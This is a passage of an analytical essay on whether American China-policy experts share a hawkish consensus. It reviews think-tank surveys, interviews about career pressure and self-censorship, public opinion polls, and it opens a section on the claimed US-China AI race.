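On the charge of groupthink, Lin and Ralston cite an analysis by Neil Ketchley and colleagues of what American think tanks wrote about the Belt and Road in the Middle East and North Africa. Ketchley's team found that reports routinely treated the initiative as a threat to American interests, although China had few projects in the region, and suggested that analysts were repeating one another in an echo chamber. The reaction to debt relief, however, suggests that researchers can still respond to new information. But Lin and Ralston tried three messages on four samples and several subgroups, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance.

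The study's main weakness is that it covers only one initiative, the Belt and Road. Lin and Ralston chose it because it touches trade, security and international institutions, and because Chinese-run ports might one day serve the Chinese navy. They treat the rating as a measure of how threatening people find China, but someone could fear China's missiles and still see the Belt and Road as little more than bad loans. Brookings noted in its review of the policy debate that Beijing had already scaled back the funding. A neutral score may therefore mean that respondents consider the programme unimportant, not that they consider China harmless. Many members of the public had probably never heard of it, and people who are unsure often pick the middle of a scale. Questions about Taiwan or advanced computer chips might have produced different gaps.

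Lin and Ralston asked these questions just before the House created its select committee, when American hostility to China was close to its height, which makes the disagreement more striking. They conclude that the consensus was overstated even then. Their evidence is good for the Belt and Road but suggestive for China policy as a whole. A gap between policymakers and professors does not show that policymakers disagreed among themselves, though the gap between the parties is better evidence of that.

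### What think tank staff believe

Cerny and Truex asked about policy much more directly. They collected the names of staff and associates from the websites of 102 think tanks and other organisations and found working e-mail addresses for 7,841 of them. They wrote to each person up to three times between August and October 2023, and 495 took the survey. Two-thirds of these respondents worked for a think tank or similar organisation, and most of the others worked for a university. Forty-three percent had some government experience, but only 27 percent claimed expertise in East Asia, so most were not China specialists. Their paper is a draft from December 2024, and Rutgers University announced a talk on it by Truex for March 2026.

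Only 31 of the 495 respondents called themselves Republicans, or 56 including those who leaned Republican. To correct for this, Cerny and Truex weighted many of their figures, counting under-represented people more heavily so that the sample matched the Washington area's party leanings and the mix of ages and genders within each party.

Half of respondents had a somewhat unfavourable opinion of China and 35 percent had a very unfavourable one, though it is unclear from the draft whether these shares are weighted. Their weighted average rating of China on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) was 33. Opinions about what to do were far more mixed. The table shows the answers of the 273 people who had been promised anonymity, combining "strongly agree" with "agree" and doing the same for disagreement. All columns except the last are weighted.

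| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Agree (unweighted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government should cooperate with China on shared concerns | 78% | 9% | 13% | 90% |
| The US military should defend Taiwan if China invades | 57% | 19% | 24% | 59% |
| COVID-19 probably leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan | 49% | 33% | 17% | 30% |
| There would be peace between the two countries if China were a democracy | 37% | 33% | 30% | 38% |
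| Without rapid action to contain China, US and allied security will be in jeopardy | 34% | 23% | 43% | 32% |
| China is a "whole-of-society threat" to the United States | 33% | 18% | 49% | 23% |
| Engagement was a failure in the long run | 28% | 29% | 43% | 25% |
| The United States should restrict Chinese students' access to its universities | 17% | 20% | 63% | 14% |
| The president should declare a new Cold War with China | 3% | 4% | 93% | 3% |

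On this evidence, the two ideas most closely associated with the new policy, that engagement failed and that China needs to be contained, each had support from about a third of foreign policy professionals or fewer. Cerny and Truex were surprised at how moderate the answers were.

They read some of the answers too generously, however. They write that respondents generally rejected the idea that the two countries are in a new Cold War, but the question was whether the president should declare one. Plenty of people who believe a cold war has begun would see no point in declaring it. Respondents also did not generally reject the idea that engagement had failed, since more than half agreed or were neutral. The weighting also raises support for the laboratory-leak theory from 30 to 49 percent and cuts support for cooperation by twelve points, and the extra Republican weight comes from the answers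 of a few dozen people at most.

Party explained some of the spread. People who leaned Republican rated China 23 on the thermometer on average, and those who leaned Democratic rated it 36. Junior staff and people with military experience were more hawkish than others. But the two parties' answers overlapped considerably, with some hawkish Democrats and some moderate Republicans.

Cerny and Truex combined the policy answers and ratings of how serious various Chinese actions were into a single index of confrontational views. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. The same people tended to believe in a whole-of-society threat, support containment and support declaring a Cold War, and hawkish answers to questions like these raise a person's score. High scorers also tended to give China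 low marks on the thermometer, as expected if the index measures confrontational views.

The index captured 38.4 percent of the variation in the answers, so most of the differences between respondents did not fall along a single scale from dove to hawk. Respondents who wanted to contain China often wanted to restrict Chinese students too, but their views on defending Taiwan were harder to predict.

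### Do experts answer differently under their own names?

If experts hide softer views for fear of the consequences, they should sound tougher when someone knows who they are. Cerny and Truex tested this by randomly assigning respondents to two groups. One group read that their answers were anonymous. The other read that researchers at Princeton University and the Carter Center, a nonprofit organisation, could see their answers, and had to type in their names before going on. Random assignment should have made the groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers should have come from the notice. Cerny and Truex registered in advance their predictions that named respondents would be more hawkish and that the effect would be stronger among younger and junior people, who had careers to build.

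The experiment supported neither prediction. In the full sample, giving a name made almost no difference to the answers. The closest to an exception was the question of whether China is an enemy of the United States, on which named respondents scored 0.27 points higher. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.5, so chance could explain the difference.

Junior staff did not become measurably more hawkish either, but senior people did, slightly. Under their own names, they rated China about five degrees colder on the thermometer and were somewhat more willing to call it an enemy. This is the opposite of the pattern expected from career anxiety, but it may be due to chance, since Cerny and Truex compared fourteen subgroups on three measures, and that many comparisons would normally produce a couple of apparently significant results. These estimates are unweighted. The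 draft reports substantially stronger effects with weights, but the weighted estimates depend heavily on the small number of Republicans.

The result is evidence against the idea that experts routinely disguise dovish opinions when they can be identified. It is weaker evidence about how they talk at public events or before congressional committees, because the names went only to two academics, who were not going to publish them and could not deny anyone a government post. Both academics acknowledge that they are Democrats with a public reputation for less confrontational views, so respondents anxious to please them had reason to sound softer. A stronger test would have told respondents that their employer or a future administration might read their answers, although few ethics boards would allow it.

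The one clear effect of the notice asking for names was that more respondents dropped out than after the promise of anonymity. The difference was about a tenth of the sample. Cerny and Truex see this as a sign that professionals are reluctant to attach their names to views on China. They may be right, but many people dislike giving their names in a survey on any subject, and there was no comparison survey on a less sensitive topic.

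The unequal drop-out also weakens the experiment, because the groups who finished were no longer fully random. According to the draft, those who left tended to be friendlier to China, and their departure should push the estimated effect toward zero. That would be right if they were the people who would have exaggerated most. If they would have answered honestly, their absence would have made the named group look too hawkish and pushed the estimate up. Their answers are missing, so nobody can tell which happened. Cerny and Truex ran several statistical checks and report that their results hold.

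### How many report pressure

At the end of the survey, Cerny and Truex asked whether respondents or their colleagues "had ever experienced social pressure to express certain views" on China policy. Of the 495 respondents, 108 (21.8 percent) said yes, 353 said no, and 34 did not answer. One passage of the draft gives 21.4 percent because it counts ten more people who did not answer. These figures are unweighted.

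The fifth of experts who said yes had not necessarily been pressed to sound hawkish themselves. They could answer yes on behalf of a colleague, and the question covered a whole career and did not specify the direction of the pressure. About 75 people described what had happened, and 60 of them described pressure to be more hawkish or more critical of China. The rest described pressure the other way or gave no clear direction. If the same proportion held for everyone who said yes, about 17 percent of the sample knew of pressure toward hawkishness, either on themselves or on a colleague, which is not negligible in a profession meant to give candid advice.

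Respondents with softer views on China were more likely to report pressure. In the least hawkish quarter of the sample, 34 percent reported it, compared with 16 percent in the most hawkish quarter. The draft does not indicate that these shares are weighted. Women reported pressure more often than men, and Asian and Black respondents more often than white respondents. Mid-career respondents reported it most often.

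The simplest explanation is that doves face more pressure. Another is that people notice pressure mainly when they disagree with those around them, so a hawk in a hawkish office would have little to report. If so, some of the difference would appear in any field where one view prevails. The survey has no data from the engagement years for comparison. Even under the second explanation, the prevailing view in 2023 was evidently hawkish.

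All of these figures are uncertain because only 6.3 percent of those invited completed the survey, and the rest may have differed from them. People with a grievance about groupthink had an obvious reason to respond, which would inflate the share reporting pressure, though people who feared for their careers may have stayed silent. The invitations came from an address at the Carter Center, whose founder, President Carter, established diplomatic relations with Beijing in 1979, and this may have drawn people who favour engagement. Weighting cannot correct any such bias because it adjusts for party, age and gender, not for how strongly people felt.

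One group's answers did shift in the experiment. Among people who reported pressure, those who had given their names were more likely to call China an enemy, to want rapid containment, to regard its military build-up as a serious threat and to favour defending Taiwan. The differences were roughly a quarter to half a point on five-point scales, which is large for a survey. This seems to match the theory's prediction that the people who feel pressure are the ones who change their answers because of it.

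Cerny and Truex describe the finding as exploratory. One reason for caution is that they asked about pressure after respondents had seen the notice about names, so the notice may have influenced who admitted to feeling it. Suppose that 50 people in each group have felt pressure, 35 of them doves and 15 hawks. In the anonymous group, all 50 say so. In the named group, 20 of the doves prefer not to complain under their own names, so only 15 doves and 15 hawks say so. Hawks would then make up half of those reporting pressure in the named group but only 30% in the anonymous group, even though nobody had changed their opinion about China.

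There is no proof that this happened. The draft reports modest differences in background between the pressured people in the two groups. Cerny and Truex corrected for these by reweighting, but reweighting works only for traits they had measured. With just 108 people across the two groups, small changes in who said yes could matter a good deal. A future study could avoid the problem by asking about pressure before assigning the notices.

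Cerny and Truex also suspect pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. Cerny told The Wire China that when everyone speaks in more confrontational language, "people are perceived to have more confrontational views than they actually do". The idea fits the gap between Washington's rhetoric and the table above. However, the draft reports no question asking respondents to guess their colleagues' opinions, so it can't show whether they misjudged them. For now, the best evidence for pluralistic ignorance is that the two researchers had guessed wrong themselves.

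### McCourt's four camps

Surveys count experts' opinions without showing which jobs those experts hold. McCourt defined his four camps of China experts by both their views and their place in the profession, drawing on 135 interviews and a large body of published work.

The strategic competitors believe China has forced a long contest on the United States, and they want to work out how to conduct it. Most are early or midway in their careers and move between government and think tanks. Pottinger is their leading figure, and the camp also includes Democrats such as Campbell and Ratner. The engagers, among them Stapleton Roy and Susan Shirk, are generally older. They think the old policy was simply a prudent way to deal with a large country. McCourt points out that few of them work on human rights or Taiwan, which makes it easier for them to see Beijing chiefly as a government to negotiate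 with.

The competitive coexisters find "competition" a vague guide to handling the rivalry, and many think the United States should invest in childcare and infrastructure because these are worthwhile regardless of what China does. They also worry that talk of a cold war will lead to violence against Asian Americans. The new Cold Warriors include the commentator Gordon Chang, the retired general Robert Spalding, and Bannon and Navarro from Trump's circle. McCourt suggests they can take harder views because most of them are closer to Congress and public opinion than to the departments that would have to carry out the policy.

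McCourt presents the camps as deliberate simplifications, and several well-known people do not fit them. Thornton sounds like an engager but accepts that the two countries compete. Mike Pompeo, as Trump's secretary of state, helped make strategic competition official policy while talking like a new Cold Warrior. A single scale from dove to hawk described the survey answers poorly, which suggests that such cases are common. McCourt does not estimate how many people belong to each camp.

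In his terms, the strategic competitors had captured policy, holding the main posts under both Trump and Biden. Brookings argues that there is no consensus, but concedes that the debate is easier to see in Congress and among outside experts than in the executive branch, where the president and a few advisers have most of the influence.

Experts also disagree about facts. In December 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, polled 79 former officials and China specialists, most of them with more than twenty years' experience and a working knowledge of Chinese. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart et al., 2026) reports that about a third expected relations to become more cooperative over the next year, a third more antagonistic, and a third little changed. Forty-one percent thought the risk of war with China over Taiwan was rising, and 24 percent thought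 it was falling. Fifty-six percent were somewhat or very concerned about China's cooperation with Russia, Iran and North Korea, while 38 percent called it a minor threat. The sample is small and most of the questions were about forecasts, but even these well-informed respondents disagreed about how dangerous the situation was.

### What the public thinks

Politicians who accuse each other of being soft on China presumably believe that voters care. Voters were hostile to China when the select committee began its work. In the spring of 2023, only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the country. *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*, a Pew Research Center analysis by Silver and Clancy (2026), reports that the figure had risen to 27 percent by March 2026, with 71 percent unfavourable. Over the same three years, favourable opinion rose from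 18 to 34 percent among Democrats and from 10 to 18 percent among Republicans.

In Pew's January 2026 survey, 60 percent of Americans called China a competitor, 28 percent called it an enemy and about a tenth called it a partner. Two years earlier, 42 percent had called it an enemy. The age gap is wider among Republicans than among Democrats. Fifty-five percent of Republicans aged 50 and over called China an enemy, compared with 32 percent of those under 50.

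Public support for a softer policy has grown faster than affection for China. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports that 53 percent of Americans in July 2025 favoured "friendly cooperation and engagement" over working to limit China's power, up from 40 percent a year earlier and the first majority for engagement since 2019. Most Americans therefore favoured a policy whose name some younger experts would not accept as a label for themselves. Two-thirds of Democrats and one-third of Republicans supported it, the widest party gap since the council began asking in 2006. Support rose most among younger people, jumping from 38 to 59 percent in a year among Generation Z, the youngest adults, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn’t Concerned About China*.

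Much of this probably has to do with Trump. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' analysis suggests that Democrats who were comfortable with competition under Biden liked it less under a president they distrusted, and that tariffs made people think about prices. The council's *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) reports that two-thirds of Americans polled in March and May 2026 said the tariffs on China had been bad for the American economy. Opinions that changed this quickly could change back under another president, but so far they have not. A newer survey, summarised alongside the council's *Affordability vs. Accountability*, again found more than half the public in favour of engagement, including a growing number of Republicans.

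Republicans are still much more hawkish on particular measures. In May 2026 six in ten wanted less trade with China even if prices rose, and seven in ten wanted to limit the number of Chinese students, according to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026). The parties were closer on technology. In the 2025 survey, majorities of both called keeping the American lead in high technology a very important goal, and majorities of both wanted to ban sales of sensitive technology to China, although Democratic support for a ban had fallen from 78 to 56 percent in a year. Majorities of both also put great importance on avoiding a war.

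The public sounds more hawkish than the experts on some questions and less hawkish on others. In 2025, 41 percent of Americans wanted to restrict Chinese students, more than twice the weighted share among Cerny and Truex's professionals two years earlier. On Taiwan, the experts sound more hawkish. Among them, 57 percent agreed that the American military should defend the island, while only 30 percent of the public wanted to help protect it by force in YouGov's *How Americans view U.S.-China relations* (2026). The questions and dates differ, so the exact gaps mean little.

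### What "consensus" can accurately mean

One of the people Cerny and Truex interviewed said that Washington agrees on the diagnosis and disagrees about the prescription. That is about right if the diagnosis is limited to a few basic points. Nearly all experts dislike the way China's government behaves, and most accept that the United States and China are rivals. They disagree about how serious the threat is, as the ratings of the Belt and Road and the forecasts about Taiwan both show.

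Hardly any experts want the president to declare a Cold War, and a large majority want to cooperate with Beijing where interests overlap. They are divided over containment, over whether engagement failed and, to a lesser degree, over fighting for Taiwan. "Consensus" is a fair word for the view that China is America's main competitor, but not for support for containment, since about a third of experts agreed with that policy and somewhat more did not.

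## How career risk changes what experts say

Experts' opinions on China vary more than Washington's public talk does, possibly in part because some experts adjust what they say to protect their careers. To study how that might happen, Cerny and Truex supplemented their survey with 55 interviews in 2023 and 2024. Most lasted between half an hour and an hour, and the researchers promised to remove anything that could identify the speaker. Forty-five of the interviewees had expertise in East Asia, a far higher share than in the survey, and the researchers sought out young, Asian, Black and conservative professionals. Because of this selection, the interviews can help show how pressure works but are poor evidence of how common it is.

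### What a view can cost

Interviewees mostly talked about who was getting ahead in Washington and who was not. Some said that people who hoped to serve in an administration watched their language, while those who had ruled that out spoke more freely. A few had given up on government work because of their views on China or a previous job. "You're not going to get anywhere swimming against the tide," one said. Analysts cannot know which future officials will read their work, so the cautious ones avoid giving any of them a reason to object, even if nobody enforces a rule.

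A consensus also rewards people who go along with it, so an ambitious analyst can conform without being afraid of anyone. Judah Grunstein, editor-in-chief of World Politics Review, argues in the magazine's article *Washington's Hawkish China Consensus Is Reaching a Point of No Return* that analysts get ahead by finding clever ways to put a consensus into practice and gain little by questioning it. He thinks young analysts feel this most, though established ones also repeat the conventional wisdom to look serious.

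The interviews support Grunstein on age. Senior colleagues had advised many of the younger interviewees to guard their reputations, and one survey respondent had been warned not to come across as a "panda-hugger". A younger woman admired a colleague who said whatever she wanted, but regarded this as a "late-stage career type attitude". Nearly all the senior interviewees, especially those close to retirement, felt little pressure. Yet in the survey experiment, junior staff did not sound more hawkish under their own names. Cerny and Truex suggest that the young people most troubled by the climate may never have entered the field. Only eight interviewees were junior, so the contrast between the interviews and the experiment may also mean little.

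Many government jobs dealing with China require a security clearance. *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026) reports that students widely believe time in China will stop them getting one. The paper was published by the US-China Education Trust, which promotes academic exchange and consulted more than fifty organisations and individuals in both countries about the shortage of American China specialists. Government agencies told the trust's working group that good candidates were harder to recruit because they feared being refused a clearance or waiting a long time for one. Fewer than 2,000 Americans a year now study in China, down from about 11,000 in 2019, though the pandemic, cuts in American funding and Beijing's visa refusals also contributed.

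The belief that experience in China hurts an applicant's chances may be wrong. USCET's executive director, Rosie Levine, said in The PIE News' *US to face "critical shortage" of expertise on China* (2026) that there was no "clear evidence" for it, but that many students were avoiding programmes there to be safe. Her admission is more credible because USCET wants more money for study in China and so has an interest in describing a crisis. Even if the belief is unfounded, it can shape careers about as much as a formal rule would.

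People with close family in China have better grounds for worry. In July 2026, a Defense Department administrative judge refused a security clearance to a 44-year-old mechanical engineer who worked for a government contractor (Harvey, 2026, *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*). The engineer had come to the United States as a student in 2006 and become a citizen in 2022, and his supervisor called him one of the company's best employees. But his parents still lived in China, and he contacted them once or twice a week. His mother had worked at a hospital's front desk, and his father was a former government clerk who had suffered a stroke. Under the rules, an applicant with relatives in a hostile country has a "very heavy burden" to show that the connection is no threat, and any doubt counts against the applicant.

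Harvey reasoned that Beijing could put pressure on the son through his parents, for example by stopping a pension. The ruling explicitly made no finding about his loyalty and was not based on anything he had said about China. The government had not objected to his four family visits there since 2018. This is a single case about an engineer with valuable technical knowledge, not a policy expert. Still, a rule like this can keep people with family in China out of officials' classified discussions, whatever their opinions. The government does have reason to be careful. USCET acknowledges that Chinese intelligence agents have approached American students in China and recruited a few.

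Contact with China can seem risky even when no security clearance is at stake. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Clouded Vision*, a scholar recalls inviting five younger colleagues to join a delegation to an international health forum at the hosts' expense. Two never replied, and the other three were keen at first but declined within days. The scholar offers this as an example of how hard exchanges have become, and mentions Americans' fear of stigma alongside scarce flights and China's new anti-espionage law. The essay does not give the five colleagues' own reasons.

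Money can also favour the prevailing view. One of Cerny and Truex's interviewees described a vicious circle in which funders first ask whether an expert can influence policy. Influential experts are those on good terms with policymakers, so someone "singing outside of the choir" looks like a poor investment. If this is right, even a funder with no opinion about China will tend to pay for the views that officials already hold. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group told The Wire China that Washington's groupthink was also spreading through its partnerships with technology companies such as Palantir and Anduril. Neither account links a particular grant to a particular opinion, so this effect of funding is plausible but undocumented.

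A few people described interference by their superiors. At one think tank, senior staff suggested wording that made China look more threatening than the author believed it was. The author felt "significant pressure" but did not make the changes. Another respondent had worked at a think tank that did not allow positive views of China. One interviewee's boss censored an article for being too critical of current policy. Cerny and Truex stress that such stories were unusual. Most participants seemed comfortable voicing their opinions at work, partly because they had chosen organisations that suited them.

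Elections affect experts less directly, through the politicians they advise. By November 2023, a year before the election, presidential campaigns and their allies had spent $18 million on television advertisements mentioning China and nearly $26 million on digital ones, according to WUFT's *Tens of millions already being spent on campaign ads naming China* (2023). Republicans accounted for 90 percent of the television money but only 58 percent of the online advertising. Democrats were also catching up in Senate races, where Republicans and their allies bought 82 percent of China-related advertisements in the 2020 campaign but only 36 percent in 2024, according to Goodwin's *As China's power grows, US election candidates are using it* (2024).

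Some of these attacks rest on very little. In a Nevada Republican primary in 2022, one candidate attacked April Becker with a clip of her saying "Happy Chinese New Year, everybody!", even though she had called for a boycott of the Beijing Winter Olympics. Kertscher (2022) reviewed campaign ads about China for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *2022 candidates use ads vowing to be tough on China* and found weak or false claims from both parties. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Kertscher why such attacks appeal to candidates: "Nobody likes China, so there's no risk of offending anyone". In 2024, Republicans suggested without evidence that Beijing might have "groomed" Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, who had taught English in China as a young man. A student considering a year in China could conclude that it might later be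 used against them.

Some evidence suggests that such attacks change what politicians do. *Getting Tough on China* (Wichowsky and Weiss, 2021) compared advertisements from the 2010 congressional elections with the China bills that members later co-sponsored. (Weiss later wrote "The China Trap".) Incumbents whose opponents had called them soft on China took tougher positions after winning re-election. The attacks may not have caused this, since opponents probably used them where voters already resented Chinese competition. This kind of pressure is also older than the current consensus, because the elections took place seven years before policy turned. And China is seldom the main issue in a campaign. The Diplomat (2022) noted that Republicans ran mostly on the economy and crime in 2022 and Democrats on abortion and democracy, while some candidates used China as a symbol of what was wrong with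 their opponents.

Some experts have more to lose than others. Chinese American interviewees often worried that people would question their loyalty. One said it was "open season" on anybody of Chinese descent to the left of Gordon Chang, the hard-line commentator, and another had received death threats from members of the public. A Black interviewee said peers were very concerned about their reputations because Black professionals "don't have many opportunities to mess up".

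### Leaving, keeping quiet, pretending and mirroring

Cerny and Truex describe four responses to these costs: leaving the field, self-censorship, preference falsification and what they call discourse mirroring. An economist who thinks the United States should drop a tariff on Chinese goods could self-censor by turning down an interview about it, or falsify their preferences by defending it. With discourse mirroring, the economist would still argue against the tariff, but on the grounds that it weakens America in its contest with Beijing.

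Leaving the field is the most drastic response and the hardest to study. Some interviewees wondered whether Washington had a place for them, and one described younger colleagues as "disillusioned, burnt out and disappointed in everything". But the interviews were with people still working in the field, so they exclude anyone who had already left and the students who never went to China. If the people who left were mostly doves, the experts who remain are more hawkish as a group, even if they all speak honestly.

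In the survey comments, one respondent wrote that any balanced remark about China prompted suggestions that the speaker was in "Beijing's pocket", and concluded, "I don't speak as much as I would". Some silence about China also comes from risks there. CFR points out that scholars who interview people in China must be extremely careful to protect both themselves and their interviewees, so a listener in Washington cannot tell which government a quiet scholar is worried about.

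Preference falsification was less common, at least on particular policies. The interviewee who coined "hawkflation" did not think colleagues misrepresented their positions on specific issues very much, but saw exaggeration on "big picture sort of vibes questions", where someone who was really a five on a ten-point scale from dove to hawk would talk like a seven. The two-point gap is one person's guess about other people, but the pattern fits the survey experiment's one faint hint of exaggeration, which came on the very general question of whether China is an enemy.

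Uncertainty can also lead experts to exaggerate threats. Another interviewee admitted to knowing less than they would like about some of the issues, and thought that people in this position leaned hawkish for fear of seeming naive. That is a sensible way to protect a reputation, since an analyst may look foolish for years after understating a threat but will look prudent after overstating one that never appears.

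Mirroring seemed to be the usual response among less hawkish experts, who acknowledged the dangers China poses before introducing a more moderate proposal. One interviewee who briefed officials and congressional staff always began by reassuring them about national security, because anyone who dismissed their concerns "would be dismissed". Some organisations avoided particular words. One interviewee called "engagement" a "dirty word", especially around members of Congress, and a survey respondent wrote that using it, or "cooperation", marked a person as a marginal voice. Organisations also presented existing programmes as ways to combat the "China threat".

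Much of this is ordinary persuasion. One interviewee compared it to marriage, in which a spouse listens better after hearing their own complaint repeated back. People outside China policy use the tactic too. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg 2025) describes appeals to fear as a long bipartisan tradition, with China and climate change as examples. A moderate proposal remains moderate even if it passes because its author called it a way to beat China, but everyone who hears that argument is told once more that China is dangerous.

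The hawks Cerny and Truex interviewed reported no need to soften their language for doves, and generally felt able to say what they thought without reassuring anyone first. If hawks did soften their language, that would roughly offset the doves' habit of toughening theirs. The hawks may have been less willing to admit to such tactics in front of two Democrats known for milder views. A simpler explanation for the difference is that people adjust what they say to suit whoever has the power to act on their advice, and in 2023 most of those people were not doves.

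Most interviewees nevertheless felt that they could be themselves and thought their colleagues could too. Mirroring could still be widespread, since people who choose their words for an audience rarely feel that they are lying. Experts also had little to hide if their views fit within the consensus. One interviewee described that consensus as a fuzzy "China bad", within which experts argued constantly over specifics such as the size of an arms package for Taiwan. Almost nobody debated whether Taiwan was worth defending at all.

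### How individual caution adds up

In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, published in the 1990s, the economist Timur Kuran explains how people who hide their opinions out of caution can mislead a whole society. When people decide what to say in public, he argues, they weigh the outcome they want, how others will treat them, and the discomfort of denying what they believe. In a large group, one person's words hardly affect the outcome, so the choice is mostly between reputation and honesty. Reputation depends on what everyone else is saying, so each person has a threshold, the amount of visible support an unpopular view needs before stating it becomes worthwhile. Because nobody can see other people's thresholds, an opinion can look secure until a small event makes support for it collapse. Kuran used the theory to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including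 many who took part.

Suppose that 30 of 100 China experts are hawks, and that all 30 say what they think. Of the other 70, career risk leads 20 to mirror hawkish language and 20 to stay silent, while 30 speak plainly. Listeners then hear 80 experts, of whom 50, or 62.5 percent, sound hawkish, although only 30 percent of the full group are hawks.

Mirroring distorts the picture more than silence does, because a dove who mirrors adds a hawkish voice as well as removing a dovish one. With the 20 silent experts and no mirroring, listeners would hear 30 hawkish voices out of 80, or 37.5 percent. With the 20 mirrorers and no silence, they would hear 50 out of 100, or 50 percent.

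Now suppose ten of the 30 plain speakers go quiet when more than 60 percent of the voices they hear are hawkish, ten go quiet above 70 percent, and ten never do. At 62.5 percent, the first ten go quiet. This raises the hawkish share above 70 percent, so the next ten go quiet too.

The same people could also move the other way. Suppose half of the mirrorers would drop the hawkish language if the share fell below 60 percent, the rest would drop it below 50 percent, and the silent experts would speak up below 40 percent. Suppose also that four of the silent experts, who have tenure and don't want to work in government, decide to speak anyway before any of the plain speakers goes quiet. The table shows both possibilities.

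| What happens | Sound hawkish | Speak plainly | Silent | Hawkish share of voices heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 30 | 20 | 62.5% |
| **Nobody intervenes** | | | | |
| Ten plain speakers go quiet | 50 | 20 | 30 | 71.4% |
| Ten more go quiet | 50 | 10 | 40 | 83.3% |
| **Four protected experts speak first** | | | | |
| The four speak plainly | 50 | 34 | 16 | 59.5% |
| Ten mirrorers drop the language | 40 | 44 | 16 | 47.6% |
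| The other ten do too | 30 | 54 | 16 | 35.7% |
| The remaining silent experts speak | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30.0% |

If four people speak up early, the share of experts who appear hawkish is an accurate 30 percent instead of 83 percent, although nobody changes their mind about China in either case. If the four waited until the others had gone quiet, the apparent share would fall only to 78 percent and nobody would join them. By then, fourteen people would have to speak up before others joined.

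These thresholds are made up, and real ones might produce no slide at all. The example also counts every mirrorer as a hawkish voice, which is fair for someone who hears only a soundbite but not for a congressional aide who reads the whole memo and notices what it recommends. If the aide saw through all the mirroring, the hawkish share would return to 37.5 percent. Colleagues who talk privately have a more accurate picture still. Cerny and Truex think hawkflation misleads mainly people who do not know the speaker well, so it probably misleads legislators, companies and the public more than other China experts.

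Washington has had dissenters with this kind of protection. Several interviewees saw a "pushback" against the dominant view, centred on Jessica Chen Weiss and Ryan Hass of Brookings, and some thought the groupthink had eased since a peak in 2022 or early 2023. That would be consistent with Kuran's theory. But one of them attributed the peak to panic over Taiwan after Russia invaded Ukraine, and panic can fade without dissent. Dissenters also needed more than courage. Another interviewee thought that people like Weiss and Hass had to be smart "or else you're going to be laughed out of the room".

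Kuran also warned that people who hide their preferences tend to hide the facts behind them. One interviewee recalled a campaign to stop American cities buying metro cars from a Chinese state-owned company, on the grounds that the cars could be used for spying. The interviewee thought this very unlikely, since China has easier ways to spy, but could not rule it out and compared the problem to an atheist's difficulty in disproving that God exists. Another suggested that people exaggerated the danger of an imminent invasion of Taiwan to get military funding from Congress, and that they found it "inconvenient" to say that there would be no war in 2027. If sceptics keep such doubts to themselves, officials hear only one side of the evidence. Several of the more hawkish interviewees disagreed that the threat was inflated and thought the government still underestimated it.

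Hawkish talk does not automatically become policy. Eric Sayers of the American Enterprise Institute told The Wire China in January 2025 that Washington had spent four years arguing over limits on American investment in China and had failed to sanction Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. Career risk may affect how experts describe China much more than it affects which measures pass.

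### Whether experts misjudge one another

Cerny and Truex suspect that all this has produced some pluralistic ignorance, with experts believing their colleagues are more hawkish than they really are. Their survey did not test this, because it did not ask respondents what they believed others thought. As support, they note that interviewees mentioned Mike Gallagher and Matt Pottinger more than anyone else, though few professionals shared the two men's views.

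Some of the interviews count against the idea that experts are misled about their colleagues' views. Many interviewees rejected the word "groupthink" and pointed to fierce arguments in Congress and in *Foreign Affairs*, so they did not believe their field was unanimous. One interviewee thought colleagues overstated their hawkishness by two points, and so was already correcting for the exaggeration.

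A survey could test whether experts misjudge their peers by asking them whether they support containing China and what percentage of other experts they think support it. If a third supported containment but the average guess was 60 percent, experts would be overestimating their peers' support on average. The sample would have to represent the field well, because otherwise the guesses might be closer to the true level of support than the survey result.

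A further experiment could show whether the misjudgement matters. Researchers would tell a random half of the experts the true figures on their colleagues' views, then invite everyone to sign a moderate public letter. If the informed half signed at a higher rate, false beliefs about colleagues had been holding them back, and publishing good surveys would help. If both halves signed at the same rate, the experts may already have known that many colleagues agreed with them, and have been worried about the people who do the hiring.

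## The claim that the United States must win an AI race

Officials in Washington began talking about an AI race with China in the same years they gave up on engagement. The claim that the United States must win this race rests on four premises, though politicians usually state it in one sentence: that both countries want the same thing, that whoever gets it first will gain a lasting advantage, that coming second would be disastrous, and that safety rules or cooperation would give the lead away. Someone can favour a very hard line on China and still think some of these premises are false.

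### From China's 2017 plan to the AI Action Plan

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing a race to that plan. The article draws on its author's research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge scholar of AI risk, and others.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." The commission wanted more federal money for AI research, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to both advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Part of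 the reasoning was compute governance, the idea that a government can control AI by controlling the chips it needs. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* identifies this idea as one of two main sources of the restrictions.

ChatGPT came out a month later. Transformer reports that senior officials then grew increasingly worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Many people in policy circles came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals for good. In its 2024 annual report, the commission Congress set up to monitor the security effects of trade with China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

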